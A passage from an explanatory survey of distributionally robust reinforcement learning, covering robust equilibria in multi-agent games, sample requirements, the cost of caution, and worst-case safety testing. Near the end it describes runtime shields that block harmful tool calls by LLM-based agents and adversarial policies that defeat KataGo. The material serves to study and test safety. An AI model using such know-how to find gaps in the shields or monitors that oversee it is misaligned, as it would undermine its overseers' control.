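However, the calculation gives player 2 the negative of player 1's worst-case value, so player 2 plans for the kernel that is *best* for player 2. The definition of a robust equilibrium requires each player to plan for its own worst case. Under that definition, choosing 1 or 2 with equal probability is a robust equilibrium, because both kernels then lead to the good state with probability 0.375 and neither player can improve its worst case by changing its policy alone. The paper also assumes rectangular sets, but the two-kernel set is not rectangular. The general claim is still true, because the Big Match is a robust game with radius zero.

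### Finding an equilibrium

Existence proofs do not provide a fast way to find an equilibrium. Computing a Nash equilibrium is *PPAD-hard* even for one-shot games with two players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but researchers know of no polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest of them.

Ordinary two-player *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, are an exception. The exception does not carry over to robust games because the robust version of a zero-sum game need not be zero-sum. The race for the loading bay is zero-sum, for example, but its two worst-case values add up to −4. Wang cites a proof by McMahan and colleagues that computing a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for two-player zero-sum games with uncertain rewards.

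Robust correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are easier to compute. Once the robust backups are known, the conditions for either equilibrium are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, so a linear program can find one in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. But the table has an entry for every joint action, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents.

For average rewards, Roch and Wang offer two methods. The first repeatedly solves a one-shot game in every state. It converges to a robust equilibrium only under extra assumptions, which hold, for example, in some fully cooperative games. The second minimises a measure of how much the agents could gain by deviating. It does not require solving any games, but it may stop at a point that is not an equilibrium.

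### How much data the agents need

Suppose that the agents have to learn the nominal kernel from samples, that the game has S states and H moves, that agent i has Aᵢ actions, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per move. Let σ be the smallest total variation radius of any agent. Shi and colleagues estimate the rows for every joint action with a generative model and then solve the estimated game backwards. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they need

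S H³ × (A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ) × min{H, 1/σ} / ε²

samples to find an ε-robust equilibrium of any of the three kinds. As with a single agent, a larger radius reduces the requirement, but here the agent with the smallest radius sets it for everyone.

The main obstacle is the product of the action counts. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, a problem researchers call the *curse of multiagency*. Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the samples needed by any method that takes a fixed number of samples for every joint action. The lower bound is the same expression with the product replaced by the largest Aᵢ, which is ten in this example. Their results leave open where the true factor lies between ten and ten billion.

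In ordinary Markov games, algorithms can avoid the product of the agents' action sets by having each agent learn from its own actions and treat the others' choices as part of the environment's randomness. This works because the expected value of the next state is linear in the transition probabilities, so averaging over the others' actions before or after computing it gives the same result.

The total variation backup is not linear, and Wang shows the resulting problem using the earlier example with next states A and B. Suppose another agent tosses a coin, and the game moves to A after heads and to B after tails. The backups for these two rows were 0 and 1/2, which average to 1/4. Averaging the rows first gives a row in which A and B are equally likely, and the backup for that row was 0.

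The correct answer is 1/4 when nature has a separate allowance for each joint action. After heads, the game is already in the worst state, so nature cannot use that allowance to do more damage, and it cannot transfer it to tails. An agent that first averaged the rows over the others' behaviour would solve a different and more pessimistic game, because nature could then use the whole allowance where it does the most damage.

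### Avoiding the product of action counts

Two earlier approaches avoid the problem by changing the uncertainty set. Jiao and Li use contamination sets, whose backup is linear, so averaging before or after it gives the same answer. In a later paper, Shi and other coauthors average the rows over the other agents' actions and define the uncertainty set around the result. This makes averaging first correct by definition, but the set then depends on the agents' policies. Ma and colleagues keep the usual kind of set, but they have to limit its size and assume that an accurate estimate of the robust backup is available.

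Wang's algorithm keeps the usual total variation sets and allows any radius. It works backwards through the moves and does the following in each state:

1. Each agent draws an action from its current probabilities.
2. The simulator returns a batch of next states for this one joint action.
3. Each agent computes the plug-in backup from the batch, using its own radius and its own values for later states, and adds its reward to get a score.
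4. Each agent uses the score to adjust the probability of the action it took, so that actions with high scores become more likely.
5. After many rounds, the mixture of all the joint policies played so far becomes the equilibrium policy for this state. The average score becomes each agent's value for the state, which the algorithm uses at earlier moves.

Each batch comes from a single row, so the algorithm never averages rows across joint actions. The earlier bound on the error of a plug-in backup holds for any row and any number of states, so the algorithm does not need an accurate estimate of every row. All the agents can use the same batch, each evaluating it with its own radius.

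With D = min{H, 1/σ}, the algorithm finds an ε-robust coarse correlated equilibrium with high probability from about

S A* H⁵ D⁴ / ε⁴

samples, where A* is the largest number of actions that any agent has. The number of agents affects the requirement only through a logarithm. The table compares the four approaches, all of which use a generative model.

| Approach | Uncertainty set | Dependence on action counts | Ten agents with ten actions each | Dependence on accuracy |
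|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate every joint action | Total variation, for each joint action | Product | 10,000,000,000 | 1/ε² |
| Use a linear backup | Contamination, for each joint action | Sum | 100 | 1/ε² |
| Average the rows first | Total variation, around the averaged row | Sum | 100 | 1/ε⁴ |
| Share batches among agents | Total variation, for each joint action | Largest | 10 | 1/ε⁴ |

The first approach finds all three kinds of equilibrium, while the guarantees for the others cover only coarse correlated equilibria.

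Wang's formula requires fewer samples than the first approach's when the number of joint actions, divided by A*, exceeds H²D³/ε². Suppose a game has ten moves, a radius of 0.1 and ten actions per agent. The two requirements are then equal at six agents for ε = 1, which is a tenth of the highest possible return, and at eight agents for ε = 0.1. Even at six agents, both formulas give ten billion samples per state, and the constant in Wang's proof would multiply that by several thousand. The result shows that the curse of multiagency is not inherent to the problem, but it does not provide a practical sample size.

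The batches account for much of the increase in the number of samples required. With a radius of zero, the backup is linear, so one sample per round is enough and the requirement falls to the order of 1/ε². It is an open question whether a better method could achieve this for positive radii without bringing back a dependence on the product of the action counts.

### Learning by playing

Without a simulator that can start from any state, the agents have to learn by playing in the nominal environment. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measures success by the total regret over K episodes. Regret in each episode is the most that any agent could have raised its worst-case value by changing its own policy.

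They prove two lower bounds. The first extends the curse of support shift to several agents by showing that in some games, every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K. The second shows that even without that problem, regret can grow at least as fast as the square root of the product of K and the number of joint actions. Ten agents with ten actions each would need on the order of 10¹⁰/ε² episodes to bring the average regret down to ε. Wang points out that the second bound concerns Nash equilibria, which are expected to be this hard to learn even in ordinary games, so coarse correlated equilibria may need less data.

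The MORNAVI algorithm combines pessimism about the dynamics with optimism in exploration. It computes worst-case values from the estimated kernel and adds a bonus for joint actions with few observations. Without the bonus, a few unlucky early results might make the agents avoid a good joint action forever.

In a large game, the agents cannot try every joint action in every state, so they must generalise from similar situations. Zheng and Lin (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, assume that every row of the kernel is a mixture of d unknown distributions, with known weights that depend on the state and joint action. They too construct a game that no online learner can learn. They then extend the single-agent remedy by assuming that the lowest worst-case value is zero for every agent. Under this assumption, they obtain a regret of about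 d H D √K.

Designers can satisfy the assumption by adding a failure state that the agents never reach in the nominal model. This does not change ordinary values, but it makes the worst case more severe. With a radius of 0.1, nature can end as many as one in ten runs at each move, with no further reward. Zheng and Lin consider this realistic for applications such as hospital treatment, where a patient may die on any day. It is less realistic for warehouse robots that rarely break down completely.

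d can also grow with the product of the action counts. If the joint actions have nothing in common, every state and joint action needs its own distribution, and d is S times the number of joint actions. The method saves data only when a few distributions describe the whole game.

*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) extends online learning to general classes of functions, such as neural networks. The regret of its method, RoMEX, grows with the square root of K. The regret bound replaces the number of states and joint actions with a coefficient that measures how well small errors on the training data guarantee accurate worst-case values for other joint policies. The bound is useful only if this coefficient is small for the game in question. In a simulated game with total variation uncertainty, RoMEX held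 up much better under changed transitions than its non-robust counterpart and performed nearly as well as an exact tabular method.

### Uncertainty about the other players

All these methods place the uncertainty in the environment, whereas a *risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium* places it in the behaviour of the other players. A *quantal response* is a policy that chooses better actions more often but does not always choose the best one. A common form chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(value/τ), where a higher τ means more random behaviour. A *risk-sensitive* agent assigns lower values to actions whose payoffs could fall sharply because of what the others do. In equilibrium, every agent responds this way to the policies that the others actually follow.

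In the junction game, suppose each driver allows for the other giving way with a probability 0.1 lower than expected, but trusts the nominal crash probability of 0.75. Without random responses, each driver gives way 60 per cent of the time in the symmetric equilibrium, compared with 50 per cent in the ordinary one. With τ = 1, the figure drops to about 53 per cent, because random responses move the policy towards an even split.

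This kind of caution gives the drivers some protection if the other vehicle is driven more aggressively, but it does not prepare them for a junction where crashes are more likely than the model predicts. In the robust Nash equilibrium, drivers give way about 67 per cent of the time, which prepares them for the more dangerous junction but not for more aggressive driving. Drivers who guard against both errors, again without random responses, give way about 77 per cent of the time.

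## What caution costs in performance

The *cost of robustness* is the nominal return that designers give up when they choose the policy with the best worst-case value over the one with the best nominal value. For the delivery vehicle, crossing is worth 6.04 in the nominal model and an error-free detour is worth 4. At a total variation radius of 0.02, the detour has the better worst case, so choosing it gives up 2.04 of nominal return per run.

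### How the cost changes with the radius

A policy's worst-case value falls gradually as the radius grows, but the performance given up for robustness can jump. For the vehicle, the loss is zero up to a radius of about 0.0105, because crossing still has the better worst case. Beyond that radius, the loss is 2.04.

The cost also can't exceed the most that the nominally best policy could lose through model error, which is 6.04 − 2.16 = 3.88 at a radius of 0.02. The robust policy is chosen to maximize worst-case value, so its worst-case value is at least that of the nominally best policy, and its nominal value can't be lower than its own worst-case value.

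This limit shrinks to zero as the radius does. A 2026 paper also called *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* proves a version for long-run average rewards. Some nominally optimal policy has a worst-case average within σH₀ of the best that any policy can guarantee, where σ is the radius and H₀ is a scale factor. If σH₀ is smaller than the error the designers can tolerate, ordinary planning is good enough and they have no reason to give up performance for caution.

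When actions vary continuously, caution can reduce performance only slightly, even at larger radii, because a small change of policy near a smooth optimum has little effect. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compares robust and nominal policies for linear systems with quadratic costs and an uncertain noise distribution. The robust policy lowered the worst-case cost without substantially raising the nominal cost, which the paper calls surprising. The vehicle can't make a similarly small change, because its only options are to cross or not to cross.

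Ignoring model error can also reduce performance. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that, in three small test models, nominal planning led to worst-case average rewards of −2, −1 and 0.1 per step, compared with the best achievable values of 0, −0.075 and 0.4.

### Xu and Mannor's trade-off curve

Xu and Mannor argued in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006) that worst-case planning discards useful information because it treats the nominal model as just another member of the uncertainty set, although the true model may well be close to it. The resulting policy can be mediocre under every model in the set, and it depends heavily on the set's boundary, which designers often choose ad hoc.

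They proposed maximising a weighted sum of the two values:

λ × (nominal value) + (1 − λ) × (worst-case value)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary planning, and λ = 0 gives worst-case planning. At a radius of 0.02, crossing scores 6.04λ + 2.16(1 − λ), while the error-free detour scores 4 for any λ. Crossing is therefore better when λ exceeds about 0.47.

Designers rarely know which λ they want, so Xu and Mannor compute the solutions for every λ. These solutions are the *Pareto efficient* policies, which have the highest nominal value for a given worst-case value. When only the rewards are uncertain, a form of linear programming finds them all in one pass, and designers can compare them before deciding how much nominal return to give up.

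One example is a machine whose running costs rise and become harder to predict as it wears out. The policy with the lowest nominal cost, 16.79, had a worst-case cost of 29.28. The most cautious policy had a nominal cost of 18.76, which was 12 per cent higher, and a worst-case cost of 25.68, which was 12 per cent lower. Other policies offered compromises between these two.

The method fails when the transition probabilities are uncertain, because the best compromise may then depend on how the agent reached its current state. In Xu and Mannor's counterexample, the agent may face a final choice between a safe action worth 5 and a risky one worth 8 in the nominal model but 4 in the worst case. One route always leads to this choice. The other leads to a reward of 10 in the nominal model and reaches the choice only if the model is wrong.

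With equal weights, an agent that arrived by the first route should take the risky action, since 8 + 4 is more than 5 + 5. An agent that arrived by the second route should take the safe action, because that route has zero probability under the nominal model. Only the worst case then matters, and 5 is more than 4. A policy that depends only on the current state can't distinguish the two routes, and Xu and Mannor conclude that the general problem is intractable.

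### Where excess caution comes from

Part of the cost buys protection against errors that could really happen. The rest comes from guarding against combinations of errors that are implausible, against outcomes that are impossible, or against errors that more data would rule out. The first two can reverse the vehicle's choice even when the radius stays at 0.02:

| Where errors can occur | Value of crossing | Value of the detour | Better worst case |
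|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 6.04 | 4.00 | Crossing |
| At one junction | 4.08 | 4.00 | Crossing |
| At both junctions | 2.16 | 4.00 | Detour |
| At both junctions and on the detour | 2.16 | 2.12 | Crossing |

In the last row, the set also includes collisions on the detour. If collisions cannot happen there, this pessimism is misplaced and pushes the vehicle back onto the route where they do happen. Designers can exclude such outcomes from the set, but this reduces protection, as described earlier.

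### Limiting how often nature can deviate

The difference between 2.16 and 4.08 comes from whether both junctions can be worse than expected. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) lets designers cap at D the number of states whose probabilities differ from the nominal model. Setting D to 0 gives ordinary planning, and setting it to the number of states gives the usual rectangular set.

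The cap has a statistical justification. Suppose a route has 100 junctions, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of behaving differently from the model. The paper's bound shows that, with at least 95 per cent probability, no more than six will deviate, whereas a rectangular uncertainty set allows all 100 to deviate at once.

Computing the best policy depends on when nature has to choose. If it must pick the deviating states in advance, the problem is NP-hard, although it becomes tractable when only the rewards are uncertain. If nature can decide during the run, the designers can work backwards and keep track of the number of deviations left, d:

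v(s, d) = max over actions of min { nominal backup with d left, worst backup with d − 1 left }

If nature has one deviation left at the first junction, the result is 4.08 whether it uses the deviation immediately (0.96 × 8 − 0.04 × 90) or saves it for the second junction (0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 90).

The second version requires the agent to notice each deviation after it happens. Grand-Clément points out that an agent normally sees only the next state, not the probabilities behind it. A vehicle that has just crossed safely can't tell whether its chance of doing so was 0.98 or 0.96. This affects planning, but not the value of a fixed policy that ignores the count of deviations. Mannor and colleagues have in mind obvious deviations, such as a storm on a helicopter route.

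One experiment simulated a shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. About ten customers normally come each day, but occasionally there is a rush of 20. A policy that allowed for roughly the expected number of rushes did about as well as one designed with full knowledge of how often they occur. Policies that planned for no rushes, or for one every day, did worse.

A related idea, *k-rectangularity*, covers other links between errors. Whatever nature has done so far, the set of remaining possibilities must be one of at most k sets, and the agent keeps track of which one applies. A cap of D deviations is the special case with k = D + 1.

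Like the shared error budget described earlier, each of these caps removes protection against errors with a common cause, such as new software in the other firm's vehicle.

### Shared factors

Designers can instead model the common cause directly, as in the friction example. The r-rectangular sets described earlier do this by building every row from a few shared distributions, or factors.

These sets often reduce caution less than one would expect. When rewards don't depend on the next state, they give the same worst-case value as a rectangular set. A given next state is then worth the same whichever row leads to it, so the most damaging version of each factor is the same for every row. Choosing the worst case separately for each row therefore doesn't lower the value any further.

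If rewards depend on the next state, the link can matter, but then even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard with a single factor. Memory can also help. In one example with two states, the same unknown distribution determines every transition, so an agent can learn about it from early transitions. With γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory guarantees −3.33, while a simple policy that bases its later actions on what happened at the start guarantees −2.66.

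### Too little data

Designers who use confidence regions are cautious simply because they have few records. With the Weissman bound, the vehicle's designers needed about 20,000 records of each junction before crossing ranked above an error-free detour under a 95 per cent confidence set. If the two junctions are alike, the designers can pool the data and need about 17,000 recorded crossings in all. With an ordinary normal approximation, they would need only about 700.

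Caution can also prevent a vehicle from collecting the data that would reduce its uncertainty. A vehicle that always takes the detour never records a crossing, so its uncertainty set never shrinks and the firm keeps losing 2.04 per run. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) describes the same problem in machine maintenance. If an operator replaces machines early, even a long log contains few records of how old machines behave.

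Derman and colleagues deal with this by adding exploration. Their agent scores each action by its estimated worst-case value plus a random multiple of the uncertainty in that estimate. The uncertainty is larger for actions the agent has rarely tried, so the agent sometimes tries them even when their worst case looks poor. This is reasonable when a bad trial wastes a little time, but much less so when it destroys a vehicle.

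#### Percentile and Bayesian criteria

Designers who have a probability distribution over models can ignore a small fraction of the worst ones. Delage and Mannor (2010) proposed criteria of this kind in *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty*. For example, a designer can look for the policy that maximizes the value it reaches or exceeds with 95 per cent probability.

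Suppose the pooled records contain 1,000 crossings and 20 collisions, and before seeing them the designers considered every success probability equally likely. The value of crossing is then above about 4.3 with 95 per cent probability, so this criterion favours crossing. The worst-case value over the Weissman set is −2.2 for the same data.

Much of the improvement comes from replacing a loose inequality, since an ordinary confidence interval also gives about 4.3. Like the Bayesian sets described earlier, the criterion depends on the prior and assumes that the junctions don't change. A percentile also doesn't measure how bad the excluded 5 per cent of models are.

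*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) requires less information. Designers specify nested sets of models with a confidence level for each, and a policy is judged under the worst probability distribution over models that respects those levels. For example, designers might believe that the error at each junction is at most 0.005 with 90 per cent probability and never more than 0.02. The effective radius is then 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0065, and crossing is worth about 4.77. Xu and Mannor show that such a problem reduces to a standard robust one with a single set, so existing algorithms can solve it.

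#### Pessimism about each action separately

Methods that learn from a fixed dataset often add more caution. A common one trains several networks to estimate the value of each action and uses the lowest estimate. Chenreddy and Delage object that taking the minimum for each action separately ignores how the estimates are related.

Suppose one network estimates the values of two actions as 10 and 2, and another estimates them as 2 and 10. Taking the minimum for each action separately gives 2 and 2, so every policy appears to be worth 2. But tossing a coin to choose between the actions is worth 6 under either network's estimates. Chenreddy and Delage replace the separate minimums with a set of joint estimates, such as an ellipsoid around the average, and report better robustness than the older method. The gain depends on whether the networks' errors are related in the way the set assumes.

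### Averages, penalties and limits on loss

Averaging over models keeps the worst one from determining the result alone, but it can hide a serious failure in that model. In the earlier example with three equally likely models, crossing has a higher average than the detour, but earns 5.64 less in the worst model. Choosing by worst-case performance instead selects the detour, which earns 6 less than crossing in the best model.

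Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, make this point in general and propose a different requirement. For every model in the set, the policy must perform within a fixed margin of the best policy *for that model*. Minimax regret uses the same comparison, but Song and Marrero use the margin to offer several actions in each state, so that a doctor and patient can choose between treatments. Every sequence of their choices must stay within the margin.

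They applied this to a model of blood pressure treatment for about 32 million American adults, each with more than one admissible treatment. The limit was 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or roughly 11 days in full health. Their method could guarantee alternatives for 93.6 per cent of these people. When they ignored uncertainty about future blood pressure and cholesterol, the recommendations met the limit for only 0.2 per cent. The worst choices within the guaranteed sets lost an average of 0.0067 life-years, or about two and a half days, compared with the nominal optimum.

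In this model, caution reduced performance only slightly and left doctors with a choice. However, the guarantee is harder to compute because finding a model that violates the limit is NP-hard even for rectangular sets, as is computing the worst-case gain over a baseline.

Adjustable penalties are the easiest remedy to apply because designers can change one number and measure the result, but choosing that number is difficult. In the hopping-robot tests by Herremans and colleagues, a radius of 0.045 to 0.075 was useful, but performance declined at 0.12.

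A single limit on error may also be wrong for different parts of the same system. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) added a constant error to one sensor reading at a time on a simulated hopping robot. An error of 0.4 in the torso's angle left the average reward at about 3,580, roughly the same as without errors. The same error in the torso's rate of rotation cut it to 415. Their method starts from a tolerable loss and calculates how much error to allow in each reading and situation. It relies on approximations, so the actual loss can exceed the target, and it covers errors in observations but not in dynamics.

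### A robust tree search that wins without model error

Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations and building a tree of their outcomes. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual average over next states with a robust backup in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*. They tested the method on Frozen Lake, a grid of 16 squares where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The agent sometimes slips and makes a random move instead of the one it chose.

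All the robust planners used a radius of 0.5, and each planner ran 4,000 simulations. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

| Planner | Plans for 30% slips, meets 10% | Plans for 30%, meets 30% | Plans for 30%, meets 50% | Plans for no slips, meets 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15 | 10 | 7 | 71 |
| Total variation | 18 | 12 | 8 | 71 |
| Chi-squared | 55 | 35 | 18 | 62 |
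| Wasserstein | 58 | 32 | 20 | 72 |

In the third column the planning model is exactly right, yet the chi-squared planner succeeds 35 per cent of the time and the ordinary one only 10 per cent. No policy can beat the nominal optimum in the nominal model, so the ordinary planner must have fallen far short of it. The last column confirms this: under the same conditions, the ordinary planner reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs when it *wrongly* assumed that the ice was not slippery. Dam and colleagues suggest that cautious decisions help even without model error, but the robust backups seem to have made up for a weak search. The experiment therefore can't show how much performance caution loses relative to good ordinary planning.

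The last column also gives a rough sense of the noise. Without slips, each move in the planning model has only one possible outcome, and nature can't change it within a chi-squared set. The chi-squared planner should therefore behave like the ordinary one, so the gap between 62 and 71 is probably chance.

A second test shows the expected trade-off more directly. A gambler starts with 5 units, tries to reach 10, and plans for a 60 per cent chance of winning each bet. Dam and colleagues varied the Wasserstein radius from 0.1 to 0.9. Small radii did better when the true chance was 60 per cent or more, and large radii did better when it was lower. They attribute the advantage of large radii to the robust planners' smaller bets, but that explanation does not extend to bets that are more likely to lose than to win, because no strategy then reaches the target more often than staking all 5 units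 at once.

For neural-network policies, RAPO's drone tests, described earlier, are better evidence that caution can be cheap.

### When cautious agents undo their own cooperation

When several agents interact, one agent's caution affects the others. In the junction game, this helped both drivers, because a cautious driver gives way. In the *stag hunt*, caution hurts both hunters. Each chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. A hunter who chooses the hare gets 3, whatever the other does. If both choose the stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who chooses it alone gets 0.

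Suppose each hunter expects the other to hunt the stag 90 per cent of the time. Hunting the stag is then worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, compared with 3 for a hare. If each hunter also allows for a probability θ that the other makes the most harmful choice, which is to stay away, the worst-case value of hunting the stag is 3.6 × (1 − θ). This falls below 3 once θ exceeds 1/6. (With a total variation set, the threshold is a radius of 0.15.) Both hunters then choose the hare and get 3.

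Each hunter's policy is a sensible response to the uncertainty, but together the two policies cause the outcome both hunters feared. The partner used to turn up nine times in ten and now never does. Reducing θ afterwards doesn't repair this, because hunting a stag earns 0 when the other hunter is after hares, so even a hunter with no uncertainty should choose the hare.

One overcautious hunter is enough to cause the collapse, because the other then has no partner. In a larger group where everyone's help is needed, the outcome depends on the least trusting member.

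Data can prevent the collapse if they come early enough. Under the same bound that required 17,000 crossings, about 82 recorded hunts with 90 per cent attendance are enough to justify hunting the stag. The hunters need far fewer records because their margin is 15 percentage points, while the vehicle's is about 1. But hunters who begin with hares never collect those 82 records. They could agree to a trial period in which each accepts a poor worst case to learn how reliable the other is.

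### Accepting the cost when harm is irreversible

The strongest reason to accept lower performance for the sake of caution is that some losses can't be made up later. A firm that makes thousands of deliveries can cover the loss of a few broken crates from its other earnings, but it can't make up for a death that way. It also can't learn the true collision rate by trial and error if the first collision closes the business.

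Caution can also sacrifice very little performance when the stakes are high. With a collision penalty of 140 instead of 90, crossing is worth 4.06 in the nominal model, compared with 4.00 for the error-free detour. At a radius of 0.02, the worst-case value of crossing is −1.76. Taking the detour therefore lowers the value per run by 0.06 if the model is right and raises it by 5.76 in the worst case. With the original penalty of 90, the detour loses 2.04 if the model is right and gains 1.84 in the worst case, so the case for caution is much weaker.

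Critics can reply that the reward should already include the full harm. If a penalty of 90 understates the harm of a collision, the designers should raise it, and beyond about 141 ordinary planning leads to the detour. Adding worst-case planning may then count the same harm twice. This reply works well when the designers trust their probabilities but doesn't help much otherwise, because a larger penalty also magnifies the effect of any error in the collision rate.

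A second reply, which is harder to answer, is that the cautious option can also cause irreversible harm. If the vehicle is carrying blood to an operating theatre, a patient may die because it took the slow route, and a patient whose doctor waits for better evidence may have a stroke in the meantime. Worst-case planning can compare such risks only if the uncertainty set covers the possible errors for both options fairly. If designers treat the slow route as free of error merely because nobody has studied its dangers, they may choose it even when it is the more dangerous option.

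## What a worst-case test shows about safety

Suppose designers report a worst-case value of 2.16 for a policy. They may have calculated the exact minimum over an uncertainty set, derived a bound from data, or searched for bad cases and reported the worst one they found. All three are called worst-case performance, but they support very different conclusions about how safe the policy is.

### Guarantees, statistical bounds and found failures

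An exact minimum is a guaranteed lower bound on a policy's value, but only for the kernels in the stated set. With a total variation radius of 0.02, crossing both junctions is worth at least 2.16 under every kernel in the set, and one kernel gives exactly 2.16.

A statistical bound, such as the −2.2 that the Weissman set gave for 1,000 pooled crossings, is the worst-case value over a confidence region built from data. At least 95 per cent of datasets give a valid bound if the junctions don't change afterwards. Any single bound may still be wrong, and the designers cannot tell from the data whether theirs is.

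The worst result found in a search shows that performance can fall at least that far, but it may fall further. Suppose a tester simulates junctions with success probabilities of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 and reports the lowest value, 4.09. The tester would conclude that crossing is better than an error-free detour worth 4, although the exact minimum at a radius of 0.02 is 2.16. More searching may lower the reported value but cannot raise it. A search that finds no failure is weak evidence of safety unless the search would probably have found a failure if one existed.

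In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) report all three kinds of result for the same system. They study software agents that use a language model to choose tool calls, such as writing or deleting a file. A filter called a *shield* blocks certain calls in certain situations. The shield must limit the probability of irreversible harm whatever the agent tries, so the worst case covers every permitted choice of action and every plausible kernel.

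In one test, the researchers used a grid of 49 squares with an unsafe block in the middle. They knew the true kernel but built the shield only from 12,000 recorded episodes. The table shows the probability of entering the unsafe block within 16 moves.

| Result | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Exact worst case under the true kernel | 0.9% |
| Upper bound from the records, with 95% confidence | 7.2% |
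| Observed rate against an adversary, 40,000 runs | 1.0% |
| Observed rate with random actions, 40,000 runs | 0.0% |

The adversary came so close to the exact figure because it followed the worst permitted policy, which Baheri and Wei could compute from the true kernel. A tester who tried only random actions would have reported no risk.

The statistical bound is eight times the exact risk, but it tightens with more data, falling for the same shield from 18.9 per cent with 3,000 episodes to 2.3 per cent with 120,000. Part of the excess comes from keeping the bound valid. The usual formulas assume a fixed sample size, but how often an agent visits a state depends on what happened earlier. Baheri and Wei therefore decide in advance how many observations of each row to use and discard the rest. As a result, the shield forbids 50.5 per cent of the available state-action pairs, compared with 25.5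 per cent if they could use all the data. When they repeated the test with 100 fresh datasets at each of two sizes, the true risk never exceeded the bound.

### Exploitability

In competitive games, the opponent's policy is usually the most important thing that can change. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines the *exploitability* of a policy in a two-player zero-sum game as

(the most that any opponent can win against the policy) − (what that opponent wins in equilibrium)

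Because the opponent's gain is the agent's loss, exploitability equals the agent's equilibrium value minus its worst-case value over all opponents. If it is zero, no opponent can push the agent below its equilibrium value.

Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1 and a loss scores -1, so the equilibrium value is 0. An opponent who always picks paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25. No other opponent does better, so the exploitability is 0.25.

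Testers cannot check every opponent in a large game, so they freeze the policy and train an *exploiter* against it. Exploitability is defined by how much the best possible opponent would win. The exploiter cannot win more than that, so its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. The bound can be loose. If the exploiter learned to always play rock against the rock-heavy player, it would break even and the tester would see no weakness.

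Low exploitability does not imply a high score. Equilibrium play in rock-paper-scissors earns nothing against the rock-heavy player, while always playing paper earns 0.25. But always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always plays scissors wins every round.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) avoids weak exploiters by using linear programming to compute exact best responses. It defines exploitability slightly differently, as the average amount a player could gain by changing only its own policy. This measure is zero exactly when the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium.

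Outside zero-sum games, a policy that scores zero on that measure has little protection, because an equilibrium policy can do badly if another agent departs from the equilibrium, as in the junction game.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) shows that a trained exploiter's results can be hard to interpret. The paper describes Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Exploiters won about 1 point per round against a version of Solly trained for only 10,000 steps, and they won less as Solly's training continued. Solly probably became harder to exploit, but the exploiters would also have won less if its remaining weaknesses were just harder for this kind of exploiter to find. The paper therefore treats its figures as lower bounds on how exploitable Solly is.

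### Strong agents that lose to trained adversaries

An exploiter that wins almost every game leaves much less doubt. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained agents for the version of Pokémon used in official championships. Their best agent won all five matches against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced one. It also won matches against an expert who had qualified for the World Championships.

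They then trained exploiters against the strongest agent from each of four training settings, including the one that had beaten the expert. After 3 million training steps, the exploiters won about 100 per cent of games against all four. An exploiter's win rate is only a lower bound on the best possible opponent's, but here a better exploiter could hardly win more. If the exploiters had won 55 per cent, the best possible opponent might have won anything from 55 to 100 per cent.

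The exploiters started from an agent that imitated human players. An exploiter that starts from random play may lose nearly every game against a strong opponent and so get too little reward to learn from. A tester might then mistake the exploiter's failure to learn for evidence that the opponent is robust.

The most detailed evidence comes from Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against a 2022 version that searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to amateur players, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness rather than by playing Go well. Human experts learned to use the same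 strategy.

Wang and colleagues found that weakness only after fixing another. An earlier adversary had tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon. They added a rule that prevented this, repeated the search, and found the more serious attack, which involves surrounding a ring-shaped group of stones.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

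- KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. The defended program never lost to the original adversary, but after further training that adversary won about 92 per cent of games.
- The researchers alternated between training the program and training an adversary for nine rounds. A new adversary then won 81 per cent of games against the final program, using less than 5 per cent of the program's training compute.
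- They replaced the program's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different neural network design. It remained vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

The newest version of KataGo in that study, from May 2024, lost 56 per cent of its games against an adversary even when it searched very deeply. A program's record against the attacks it trained on is therefore a poor measure of its worst case, so testers need to train new adversaries against the final version.

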